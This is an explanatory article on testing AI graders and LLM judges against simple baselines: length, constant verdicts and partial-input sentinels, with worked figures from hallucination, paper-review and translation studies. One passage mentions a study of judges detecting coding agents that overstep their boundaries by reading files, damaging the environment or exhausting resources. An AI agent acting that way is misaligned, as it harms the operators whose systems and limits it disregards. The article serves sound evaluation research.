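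Whether a grader adds information depends on the predictor's limits. A good LLM judge can give logistic regression a usable signal about whether a proof is valid, because logistic regression can't determine that from raw text. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out everything the verdict reveals, since the judge computes it from the same question and answer. By the classical definition of information, which assumes such a predictor, the judge adds nothing to the text.

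Half of the 200 long and short answers from earlier are correct, so the log score without any inputs is 1 bit per answer. Knowing the length reduces it to 0.88. Adding the grader that responded only to length leaves it at 0.88, so that grader's conditional usable information is zero. Adding the grader that ignored length instead reduces it to 0.83, a gain of about 0.056 bits per answer. A developer can convert such a gain into the number of human labels that the grader saves.

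### Length and hallucinations in chest X-ray reports

In some tasks, length alone predicts errors so well that other inputs add little. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) had six AI models interpret 856 chest X-rays. Each model described the image, answered a yes-or-no question about one medical finding and suggested possible diagnoses, which produced 15,408 outputs. A keyword-matching program checked the outputs for hallucinations, which here included both invented and missed findings.

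A logistic regression on length alone predicted the hallucinations with an AUC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised this only to 0.858. None of these additions is a grader, but the result shows how high a simple baseline can set the bar. A grader with an AUC of 0.84 on these outputs might look impressive and still add nothing to a character count. (Wang and Li also report an AUC of 0.782 for raw length. Logistic regression on a single input normally preserves its ranking, so the two figures should be nearly equal, and the higher one may come from a different subset of the outputs.)

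The type of question is informative, even though adding it to length gained little. Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate was 33% for yes-or-no questions, 87% for descriptions and 95% for diagnoses. These rates imply that question type alone would have an AUC of about 0.84, almost the same as that of length. Answers to yes-or-no questions are short, so length and question type contain much of the same information, and in a nested comparison shared information counts toward whichever input comes first. If Wang and Li had started with question type, adding length would have gained little.

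They also calculated the AUC of length for each type of question. It was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, where length was useless. Even the 0.789 may have more to do with which system wrote the output than with length. One of the six systems, BiomedCLIP, only lists matching findings, in about 130 characters, while the others average between 1,400 and 2,750 characters when asked for diagnoses. BiomedCLIP produced about two-thirds of the hallucination-free outputs for the diagnosis question. Knowing only whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUC of about 0.77.

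### Comparing answers of similar length

Another way to control for length is to divide the answers into bands of similar length and test the grader within each band. If length varies little within a band, a grader can't succeed there by responding to length alone.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, used this method to check a program that they call a critic. It monitors an AI agent's tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as a request to book a flight. The critic flags a call if the agent has made up a detail that the user never gave, such as the date, or has chosen the wrong tool. They compared it with a separately trained LLM judge on about 300 calls:

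| Length of the call (characters) | Share hallucinated | Critic's AUC | Judge's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90 to 127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128 to 173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 to 853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| Longest tenth (292 or more) | 65% | 0.865 | 0.803 |

Longer calls contained hallucinations more often, so length is somewhat informative. But based on the shares in the first four rows, a predictor given just a call's length band would have an AUC of only about 0.59. The critic's AUC is above 0.95 in all four bands, so it must be using something else.

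The evidence is weaker for the longest calls. The fourth band runs from 174 to 853 characters, a range wide enough that length could still matter within it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh therefore looked at the longest tenth separately, but it contains only 31 calls, and the critic's AUC there has a standard error of 0.08.

Banding by length does not rule out other simple explanations. The critic might, for example, only check whether each detail in the call appears somewhere in the conversation. A baseline that did this had an AUC of 0.67, far below the critic's overall 0.966. The baseline did poorly because about half of the made-up values also appear in the conversation, often in an unrelated context.

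Grouping outputs into length bands makes no assumption about how errors vary with length, but an ordinary regression does. In the X-ray study, the hallucination rate was 59% for the shortest fifth of outputs, 35% for the next fifth, and then 75%, 93% and 97%. A logistic regression on length assumes that risk only rises or only falls as length increases, so it would give inaccurate estimates for the shortest outputs. A grader that only tracked the dip would then appear to add information. A developer can avoid this by using the bands as inputs to the baseline model or by fitting a curve that can both fall and rise.

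### Overfitting and small samples

Adding an input to an ordinary regression can't worsen its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the input is pure noise. If a grader returns ten random scores per answer, a regression of 50 labels on those scores will on average appear to explain 10/49, or about 20%, of the variance. The nested comparison therefore tests both models on answers that weren't used to fit them. For the same reason, Fair and Shiller used only forecasts based on earlier data. They pointed out that a model with enough parameters could reproduce past outcomes perfectly and receive a weight of 1 in their regression, whether or not it was any good.

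The test answers also need to be independent of those used for fitting. Wang and Li's 15,408 outputs came from 220 patients, an average of 70 per patient. If outputs about the same patient are in both the fitting and test data, a model can appear to predict well because it has learned about particular patients. Splitting the data by patient, or by question for ordinary question answering, avoids this problem.

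If the grader is useless, the baseline and combined models become nearly identical as the data grow, and the statistic in Diebold and Mariano's significance test may no longer follow its usual distribution. Clements and Harvey note that nested models like these need a different analysis. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) instead tests whether the best combination of the two models' forecasts gives the larger model any weight. A simple alternative is to shuffle the grader's scores among answers of similar length many times, repeat the whole comparison each time, and count how often the shuffled scores produce a gain as large as the real ones do.

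Detecting a small gain takes many labels. When a grader adds one weight to a logistic regression, the number of independent labeled answers needed for an 80% chance of significance at the 5% level is roughly 5.7 divided by the gain in bits. The grader that gained 0.056 bits would need about 100 answers. Detecting a gain of 0.0014 bits, the average that Vaticinus found for language models beyond the market price, would take about 4,000. The gain is also likely to be very small when almost all labels are the same, a problem that Hunsley and Meyer describe for tests of rare psychological disorders.

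### When the baseline is measured badly

A larger sample does not help if the baseline is a noisy measure of what it is supposed to represent. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to about zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were a poor measure of temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions using the ratings, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat.

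More data makes this error more likely, because the leftover effect of temperature becomes easier to detect. In one set of calculations with unreliable measurements, the false-positive rate was meant to be 5% but was 19% with 300 observations and 76% with 30,000, even though the underlying correlations were weaker in the larger sample.

If a baseline such as writing style is measured by one rater's impression, a grader that also responds only to style would appear to add information, because two noisy measurements of style are better than one. The grader would improve predictions, but this wouldn't show that it detects anything other than style. Length avoids this problem because a character count has almost no measurement error.

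### Why net reclassification can reward a useless grader

Medical researchers often test whether a new marker, such as a protein in the blood, improves predictions of disease. A popular measure is the net reclassification improvement, also known as the net reclassification index. In its simplest form, it compares each person's predicted risk before and after adding the marker:

(share of cases whose risk rises − share whose risk falls) + (share of non-cases whose risk falls − share whose risk rises)

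It ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive value is supposed to mean that the marker helps. But it counts only the direction of each change, so it can be positive even when the changes contain no new information.

In the example of the 200 answers, correct answers are the cases. A baseline model gives long answers a 60% chance of being correct and short ones 40%. A developer adds a useless grader, and the new model gives 70% and 30%, still based entirely on length. The probability rises for 70 of the 100 correct answers and falls for 30, which adds 0.40 to the index. It falls for 70 of the 100 wrong answers and rises for 30, which adds another 0.40. The index is therefore 0.80, although the grader added no information. The index would still be 0.80 if the new model gave 99% and 1%, even though the Brier score would worsen from the baseline's 0.22 to 0.29.

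Overfitting can have a similar effect, because a model that has fitted noise tends to make overly extreme predictions. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that the index is likely to be positive for an uninformative marker even on a large, separate test set. They attribute this to the index not being a proper score. Poor calibration can inflate the index, but it can't make a useless marker look good on the Brier score or measures based on the AUC.

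In *Net Risk Reclassification P Values*, Pepe, Janes and Li (2014) simulated studies with four markers that had no predictive value. They found so many false positives in tests based on the net reclassification index that they called for researchers to stop reporting its significance levels. Tests of the change in AUC rarely gave a false positive. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the two nested models using their log scores, gave one about 5% of the time, the intended rate.

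## How does a grader compare with always giving the same verdict?

A nested comparison needs the label and score of every answer, but published studies often give only summary figures such as accuracy. Readers can usually use those figures for a simpler check, working out what a grader that always gives the same verdict would have scored on the same items. Such a grader can score high on accuracy and F1, but never on kappa or balanced accuracy.

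### Accuracy and F1

If a share *p* of the items are positive, such as papers that a conference accepted, a grader that always accepts has an accuracy of *p*, and one that always rejects has an accuracy of 1 − *p*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates the accuracy of always predicting the more common verdict for LLM judges' verdicts on the medical benchmark HealthBench. It was between 76% and 89%.

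F1 combines precision, the share of "accept" verdicts that are correct, with recall, which is another name for the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A grader that always accepts has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A grader that always rejects has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. F1 therefore penalizes only the grader that always rejects.

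The table compares the two constant graders with an invented grader that has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 at every base rate. The invented grader's balanced accuracy is always 0.80, while the constant graders' is always 0.50.

| Base rate *p* | Accuracy, always reject | Accuracy, grader | F1, always accept | F1, grader | Kappa, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
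| 30% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

An F1 of 0.80 would be excellent at a base rate of 10%, but at 70% it is worse than always accepting. At 90%, the invented grader has a lower F1 and a lower accuracy (0.80 against 0.90) than the grader that always accepts.

Some researchers instead compare a grader's F1 with that of a random grader. *MoVa* (2025), a study of moral values in text, uses a random grader that answers "positive" at the base rate, and shows that its F1 equals the base rate. In one task this is 0.19, but always answering "positive" would get 0.32. If the base rate is *p*, a random grader that answers "positive" for a share *q* of items has an F1 of 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). This rises with *q*, so always answering "positive" is the strongest uninformative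 baseline for F1.

In 2015, Flach and Kull proposed a correction that rescales precision and recall relative to the base rate, *p*. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes it. Applied to F1, the rescaling is (F1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) × F1). Whatever the base rate, a perfect grader scores 1 and a grader that always accepts scores 0.5.

A grader that always gives the same verdict can also be hard to beat when there are more than two possible verdicts. In one task, *JudgeSense* (2026) had 25 LLM judges rate the coherence of texts with a number. A judge that always answered "4" would have been right 34.8% of the time. The best real judge was right 45.2% of the time, and only 6 of the 25 reached 40%.

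### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its number of positive verdicts but assigned them at random. If a share *p* of the labels are positive, a grader that always accepts agrees with *p* of them. Its chance agreement is also *p*, so its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. A grader that always rejects also has a kappa of 0.

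For any other grader, kappa depends on the base rate. If the grader accepts a share *q* of the items, then

κ = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

The invented grader has a kappa of 0.60 when half the items are positive, 0.35 when 10% are, and only 0.06 when 1% are.

Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits unbalanced data. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) prefers it to F1 on the grounds that it is robust to imbalance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out on the grounds that it collapses when one label dominates. Both have a point. Kappa gives no credit to a grader that always returns the same verdict, whatever the base rate, but kappas from datasets with different base rates are not comparable.

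*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* relies instead on raw agreement and two other measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which stay high when one label dominates. But they also stay high for a constant grader. If 95% of the labels are the same, a grader that always gives that label gets a PABAK of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.95.

Rare labels can shrink kappa toward zero, but they can't make it negative. By the formula above, kappa is negative only if the hit rate is below the false-alarm rate. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when coding agents overstep their boundaries. The judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for damage to the computing environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The study attributes negative values like these largely to the rarity of such violations, but rarity doesn't explain why they are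 below zero.

For example, suppose that 2 of 200 runs contain a violation and the judge flags two other runs. The judge agrees with the labels 98% of the time and has a kappa of −0.01, and it has missed every violation. (With only two violations to find, this is still weak evidence that the judge is bad.)

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with the labels of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and found that agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.69, which requires one label to be much more common than the other. With two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 0.50 and this judge's kappa would be 0.70. Balanced labels therefore lower chance agreement, but the study says they raise it and attributes the gap to them.

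### Youden's J and comparisons between models

Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same difference that Peirce calculated for Finley's forecasts. It is 0 for any grader that always gives the same verdict. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank graders in the same order.

*Balanced Accuracy* argues that J is the right measure when developers use a grader to compare how often different models fail. If a model's true failure rate is *x*, the grader will flag a share *y* of its responses:

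*y* = false-alarm rate + J × *x*

When the true failure rates of two models differ by 10 points, a grader with a J of 0.6 will show a difference of 6 points on average, while a constant grader will show none.

In one example from *Balanced Accuracy*, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
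| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and F1 favor Judge B, and balanced accuracy favors Judge A. Accuracy also ranks both judges below one that never flags anything.

*Balanced Accuracy* also reports 100,000 simulated choices among three judges that each ranked five models by failure rate. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew hit and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. Real candidates are rarely that bad, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could be different for them.

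The argument also leaves out random noise. J determines how much of a difference between models survives, but graders that flag fewer responses usually have less noise. In another example from *Balanced Accuracy*, 20% of responses are violations. Judge A catches 25% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and Judge B catches 20% with no false alarms. *Balanced Accuracy* rates Judge A as better because its J is higher, 0.225 against 0.20. But the number of responses needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to *y*(1 − *y*)/J², where *y* is the share of responses the judge flags. Judge A flags 7% and Judge B 4%, so Judge A would need about a third more responses. The correlation between verdicts and labels takes both J and the noise into account, provided that the base rate is similar to the one in actual use. It is 0.35 for Judge A and 0.41 for Judge B. The simulation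 did not test correlation.

The argument for J also assumes that the grader has the same hit and false-alarm rates for every model, and this assumption can be badly wrong. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an AI reviewer called SAR on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. SAR recommended accepting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, so its J was 0.24. If these rates applied to all papers, SAR would accept at least 52% of any large batch. Yet it accepted only 41% of papers by the AI agent Claude Code and 5% of those by Kimi Code, presumably because many of the agents' papers were worse than a typical rejected ICLR paper. We therefore can't use SAR's J on human papers to convert its acceptance rates for the agents' papers into true ones.

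### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, generates ideas for machine learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Its developers also built an automated reviewer, and they cite its scores as evidence that newer language models produce better papers. The reviewer writes five reviews of each paper and combines them into one decision.

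Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, compared these decisions with those of ICLR. For a human baseline they used an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, which in 2021 sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. They treated one committee's decisions as the reference labels for the other's. The rows marked "calculated" are not in their results table but follow from the published figures:

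| Papers | Share accepted | Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017–2024 | 35% | Automated reviewer | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| | | Always reject | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |
| | | Always accept (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ICLR 2025 | 44% | Automated reviewer | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | | Always reject | 0.56 | 0 | 0.50 |
| | | Always accept (calculated) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
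| NeurIPS 2021 | 27% | Human committee | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| | | Always reject (calculated) | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| | | Always accept (calculated) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the 2017–2024 papers, the automated reviewer is no more accurate than always rejecting, but it is clearly informative. It accepts 83% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 45% of those that ICLR rejected. Since ICLR accepted 35% of all the papers, a paper that the reviewer accepts had about a 50% chance of acceptance at ICLR, while one that it rejects had about a 14% chance. The reviewer is also more lenient than ICLR, accepting about 58% of the papers.

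Yamada and colleagues emphasize that the reviewer's F1 is higher than the human committee's. But always accepting would also give a higher F1 than the humans', at 0.52 on the earlier papers and 0.61 on those from 2025. This is partly because the human figure comes from a pool with a lower acceptance rate, which reduces F1. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain the result. The reviewer and the human committee have about the same balanced accuracy.

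The reviewer's F1 beats that of always accepting by 0.10 on the earlier papers, but by only 0.06 on the 2025 papers. The published margin of error for each F1 is 0.09, so the 2025 advantage could be due to chance, although a direct comparison on the same papers would be more precise. The reviewer's balanced accuracy is 0.66, with a margin of only 0.03, which is well above the 0.50 that always accepting would score.

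F1 also gives the wrong impression of how the reviewer's performance changed on the 2025 papers, which are too recent for the underlying model to have seen their decisions during training. F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66. F1 rose because a larger share of the 2025 papers was accepted. If 35% had been accepted, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given an F1 of 0.59.

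Some of the alternative designs that the developers tested nearly always gave the same verdict. When they told the reviewer to accept papers if it was unsure, it accepted every good paper and 88% of the bad ones. Its F1 was 0.54, above the human score of 0.49, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.56. Accuracy can also be misleading, because it can favor a grader that rejects most papers. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the reviewer rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, yet its accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.65 in the same test for o4-mini, the model that the developers eventually chose. Balanced accuracy was 0.54 with GPT-4o and 0.72 with o4-mini.

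*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made a stronger claim for an earlier version of the reviewer. It tested the reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022 and reported "superhuman F1 Scores", 0.57 against the same human figure of 0.49. The paper's table is slightly inconsistent about how many of these papers ICLR had accepted. The accuracy of always rejecting, 0.59, implies 41%, while the language models' results imply about 37%. Always accepting would therefore have had an F1 of between 0.54 and 0.58, so the reviewer may not have done better than a constant grader on this measure. In the same table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.55 while accepting about 97% of the papers, before Lu and colleagues adjusted its threshold. The reviewer's verdicts did contain information, because its balanced accuracy was 0.65, which is about the human level.

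### GUIDE and the missing figures

Readers can often work out balanced accuracy when a study does not report it. *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges research ideas from summaries of a paper's abstract, contributions, method and experimental setup. On a test set of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, the system predicted the conference's decisions with an accuracy of 69.1% and an F1 of 50.1%. The test set has 319 accepted papers, so always predicting rejection would be right 68.1% of the time. Across all submissions, of which the conference accepted 31.7%, it would be right 68.3% of the time.

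An accuracy of 69.1% means 309 errors. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

so an F1 of 0.501 implies about 155 hits. GUIDE therefore missed 164 of the 319 accepted papers and wrongly accepted 145 of the 681 rejected ones. Its hit rate is 0.49, its false-alarm rate 0.21 and its balanced accuracy 0.64. The results also fit another figure that Liu and colleagues report, that ICLR accepted 51.3% of the 30% of papers that GUIDE rated highest. By this calculation, GUIDE accepted 300 papers and was right about 155 of them, or 52%.

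Liu and colleagues also ran the AI Scientist's reviewer on these papers with three other language models. The same calculation gives their balanced accuracy:

| Grader | Papers accepted | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 30% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 0.64 |
| AI Scientist reviewer, DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 0.54 |
| AI Scientist reviewer, QwQ-32B | 69% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 0.50 |
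| AI Scientist reviewer, GPT-4.1-nano | 17% | 61.2% | 20.8% | 0.49 |
| Always accept (calculated) | 100% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 0.50 |
| Always reject (calculated) | 0% | 68.1% | 0% | 0.50 |

GUIDE is only one point more accurate than always rejecting, and its F1 is less than two points above that of always accepting. Both measures are needed to tell it from a constant grader, because no single constant verdict does well on both. GUIDE's F1 is also about the same as that of the reviewer with DeepSeek-R1, which accepts nearly everything. With QwQ-32B or GPT-4.1-nano, the reviewer did no better than chance.

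Comparing a grader with a constant verdict requires the base rate. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AI reviewer matched ICLR's decision on 76.2% of 650 papers with one language model and 67.2% with another. It doesn't report how many of those papers ICLR accepted. If ICLR accepted 32% of them, always rejecting would have matched 68% of the decisions, more than the weaker version of the reviewer. If ICLR accepted half, a constant verdict would have matched only 50%, far fewer than either version.

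### A reviewer tested on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers

A grader that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative items, where accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) used such test sets for models it trained to predict conference decisions from a paper's text or from images of its pages. The best model on ICLR papers was 68.3% accurate. It accepted 69% of the accepted papers and rejected 67% of the rejected ones.

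At a realistic acceptance rate of 32%, the same rates would give 67.6% accuracy, slightly below the 68% for always rejecting. Konan and colleagues calculate that at ICLR's real acceptance rate, 47% of the model's "accept" verdicts and 82% of its "reject" verdicts would be right. Like Finley's tornado alarms, the "accept" verdicts would be wrong more often than right, but an editor could still use the model to decide which papers to read first.

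F1 is still misleading on an equally split test set, however. Always accepting has an F1 of 0.67, and the PaperScorer model has only 0.68. If 32% of papers were accepted, the figures would be 0.48 and 0.58, so the model's advantage would look much larger even with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

The mix of accepted and rejected papers used for training also matters. Before training, one of Konan and colleagues' language models accepted 99.9% of the ICLR test papers. Training on the natural mix, in which most papers were rejected, pushed models toward always rejecting. On a second set of papers, from the preprint server arXiv, a text model trained this way was 50 percentage points more accurate on rejected papers than on accepted ones. Training on equal numbers of each reduced the gap to less than 2 points.

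## How much of a grader's performance can length, style or part of the input reproduce?

A constant grader uses none of the input, so it is usually easy to beat on a suitable measure. Researchers build harder baselines by giving a predictor some of the input, but not enough to do the task. A surface baseline uses only the form of an answer, such as its length, punctuation or choice of words. A partial-input baseline gets some of the text in full, but not everything the task requires. For example, a predictor that never receives the question can't check whether an answer fits it. If the predictor still tells right answers from wrong ones, the labels must be predictable in some other way.

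### How to build these baselines

The procedure has three steps:

1. Remove something that a grader needs from every item, such as the question, the source text or everything except the word count.
2. Train a predictor of the reference labels on what remains. This can be as simple as a cutoff on length or as complex as a fine-tuned language model.
3. Test the predictor on items it was not trained on, using the same labels and the same measure as for the grader.

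The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied one. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The classifier succeeded because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses followed patterns, such as often using negative words like "nobody" in contradictions. A model with 88% accuracy on SNLI would be 54 percentage points better than guessing but only 21 points better than this classifier.

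The same concern arose earlier in essay scoring. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, from the 1960s, predicted teachers' grades from measurable features that included essay length. After a 2012 competition among commercial scoring programs, the organizers concluded that the best ones could match human raters. Les Perelman reanalyzed the data in 2014 and argued that the programs gave far too much weight to length, so that a word count could reproduce much of their scoring. Length predicts human grades partly because students with more to say write more in a timed test.

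Even if a baseline can predict the labels without doing the task, the grader may still be doing the task properly. A baseline's failure is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because a stronger predictor might find one.

### Sentinel metrics in machine translation

Machine translation has some of the most systematic tests of this kind. Its graders, called metrics, compare a translation with the source text, a human translation (the reference), or both. An annual competition at the WMT conference ranks metrics by how well their scores match those of human experts. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 competition, which included three "sentinel" metrics that Perrella and colleagues had designed as a warning system. Each sentinel is a model trained on human scores from earlier competitions, but it receives only the source, only the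 reference or only the translation.

The source-only and reference-only sentinels never receive the translation, so they give every translation of a passage the same score. A good method of ranking metrics should put them last. The translation-only sentinel can detect awkward language but can't check whether the meaning is right.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared four ways of ranking the 26 metrics on English–German translation. BLEU, in the last row, is an old but still common metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

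| Metric | Pooled correlation | Correlation within passages | Pairwise accuracy | Pairwise difference correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| Translation only | 0.306 (10th) | 0.298 (11th) | 0.517 (6th) | 0.223 (16th) |
| Source only | 0.262 (13th) | 0.000 (last) | 0.429 (last) | 0.000 (last) |
| Reference only | 0.246 (15th) | 0.000 (last) | 0.429 (last) | 0.000 (last) |
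| BLEU | 0.149 (22nd) | 0.196 (22nd) | 0.431 (23rd) | 0.151 (23rd) |

By pooled correlation, the source-only sentinel beats BLEU and even CometKiwi, a trained metric that reads both the source and the translation. The pooled correlation puts all translations of all passages into one calculation, so a metric gets credit for knowing which passages are difficult. An invented example with two passages and two translation systems, A and B, shows the effect:

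| Passage and system | Human score | Source-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy passage, A | −1 | −2 |
| Easy passage, B | −3 | −2 |
| Hard passage, A | −9 | −10 |
| Hard passage, B | −11 | −10 |

The pooled correlation is 0.97, although the source-only scores can't be used to tell that A is the better system. A source-only metric's pooled correlation can be at most the square root of the share of variance in human scores that lies between passages. Here that share is 94%. In the WMT data, a passage's human score is the sum of its error penalties, so long or difficult passages tend to have worse scores whichever system translates them.

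The other three statistics compare only translations of the same passage. The within-passage correlation is the average of the correlations for each passage. If a metric gives all translations of a passage the same score, the correlation for that passage is undefined and counts as zero.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose the pairwise difference correlation, which takes the difference in score between every two translations of the same passage, pools these differences across passages and calculates a single correlation. In the example, the human scores differ by 2 points in each passage and the source-only scores by 0, so the sentinel again gets zero. Dilanni and Deutsch prefer this to averaging the correlations for each passage, which are each based on fewer than 30 translations. If all but one of those translations are perfect, a trivial flaw in the remaining one becomes an extreme outlier. However,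 a single extreme score can also distort their measure.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the metric and the human experts agree about which translation is better, or agree that the two are tied. The source-only sentinel calls every pair a tie, so its accuracy of 0.429 means that the experts scored 42.9% of pairs as ties. The procedure also sets each metric's tie threshold to the value that maximizes its accuracy, so no metric can score below 0.429. BLEU's accuracy is 0.431, almost the same as the sentinel's, and the best metric closes only 20% of the gap between the sentinel and perfect agreement.

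The translation-only sentinel is a much stronger baseline. Its pairwise accuracy exceeds the constant grader's by 0.088, which is 78% of the best metric's margin. In the official 2024 ranking, which averages pairwise accuracies over three language pairs for both single passages and whole systems, it came 12th of 26. It scored 0.650, compared with 0.725 for the winner and 0.513 for the other two sentinels. Eight real metrics, including BLEU, were in lower rank groups than the translation-only sentinel, and one of them shared last place with the other two. (Freitag and colleagues had dropped ordinary correlation from the ranking that year.)

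Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that the translation-only sentinel mainly detects problems of fluency and style. These problems do lower human scores, so the sentinel's scores contain real information, but if a metric only matches the sentinel, there is little evidence that it compares meanings. The sentinel ranks lower on their measure than on pairwise accuracy because pairwise accuracy rewards detecting frequent errors, while their measure gives more weight to errors that the experts consider serious. The low rank alone is weak support for their measure, since they set out to find one that ranks sentinels low. But they also tested two additional rounds of human scores from the 2023 competition as if they were metrics. Their measure ranked these first and second for English–German, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

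The right way to pool depends on the use. A translation agency deciding which passages to send to a human editor could benefit from a source-only metric, since translations of hard passages are more likely to contain errors. The same metric is useless for choosing between two systems that translate the same passages.

### Do real metrics use the source?

The sentinels show what can be predicted from part of the input, but not which inputs a real metric relies on. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested which inputs matter to three metrics that normally use both the source and the reference. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence.

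| Metric | Original score | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET's average score hardly fell when the translation was unrelated to the source. The newer metrics XCOMET and MetricX responded strongly to replacing either the source or the reference. For MetricX, replacing the reference had 1.7 times the effect of replacing the source in translations into English, but about the same effect in translations out of English.

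Gain and colleagues argue that the source should matter much more than the reference, because it defines what a correct translation is. This is debatable when the reference is good, since the reference then expresses most of the source's meaning in the same language as the translation, which makes comparison easier. Relying on the reference becomes a problem when it is wrong or settles an ambiguity that the source leaves open. The swap test is also crude, because a metric could respond to a completely unrelated source and still miss a subtle mistranslation.

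An earlier collection of test cases, from which Gain and colleagues took their translations, contains subtler errors. Each case pairs a good translation with one that has a particular mistake, such as an idiom translated word for word. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) reported in *ACES* that metrics with access to a reference still relied too heavily on it and too little on the source. The two metrics with the highest overall scores don't use a reference. BLEU outscored only a random baseline that turned the name of the translation system into a score.

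Strong sensitivity to the source doesn't guarantee better predictions of human scores. Testing whether the source helps requires comparing a grader's performance with and without it. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-Turbo compared translation systems. It was 89.1% accurate when given the reference and the translation, and 87.6% accurate when also given the source. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now a very old model, so this result is weak evidence about current judges.

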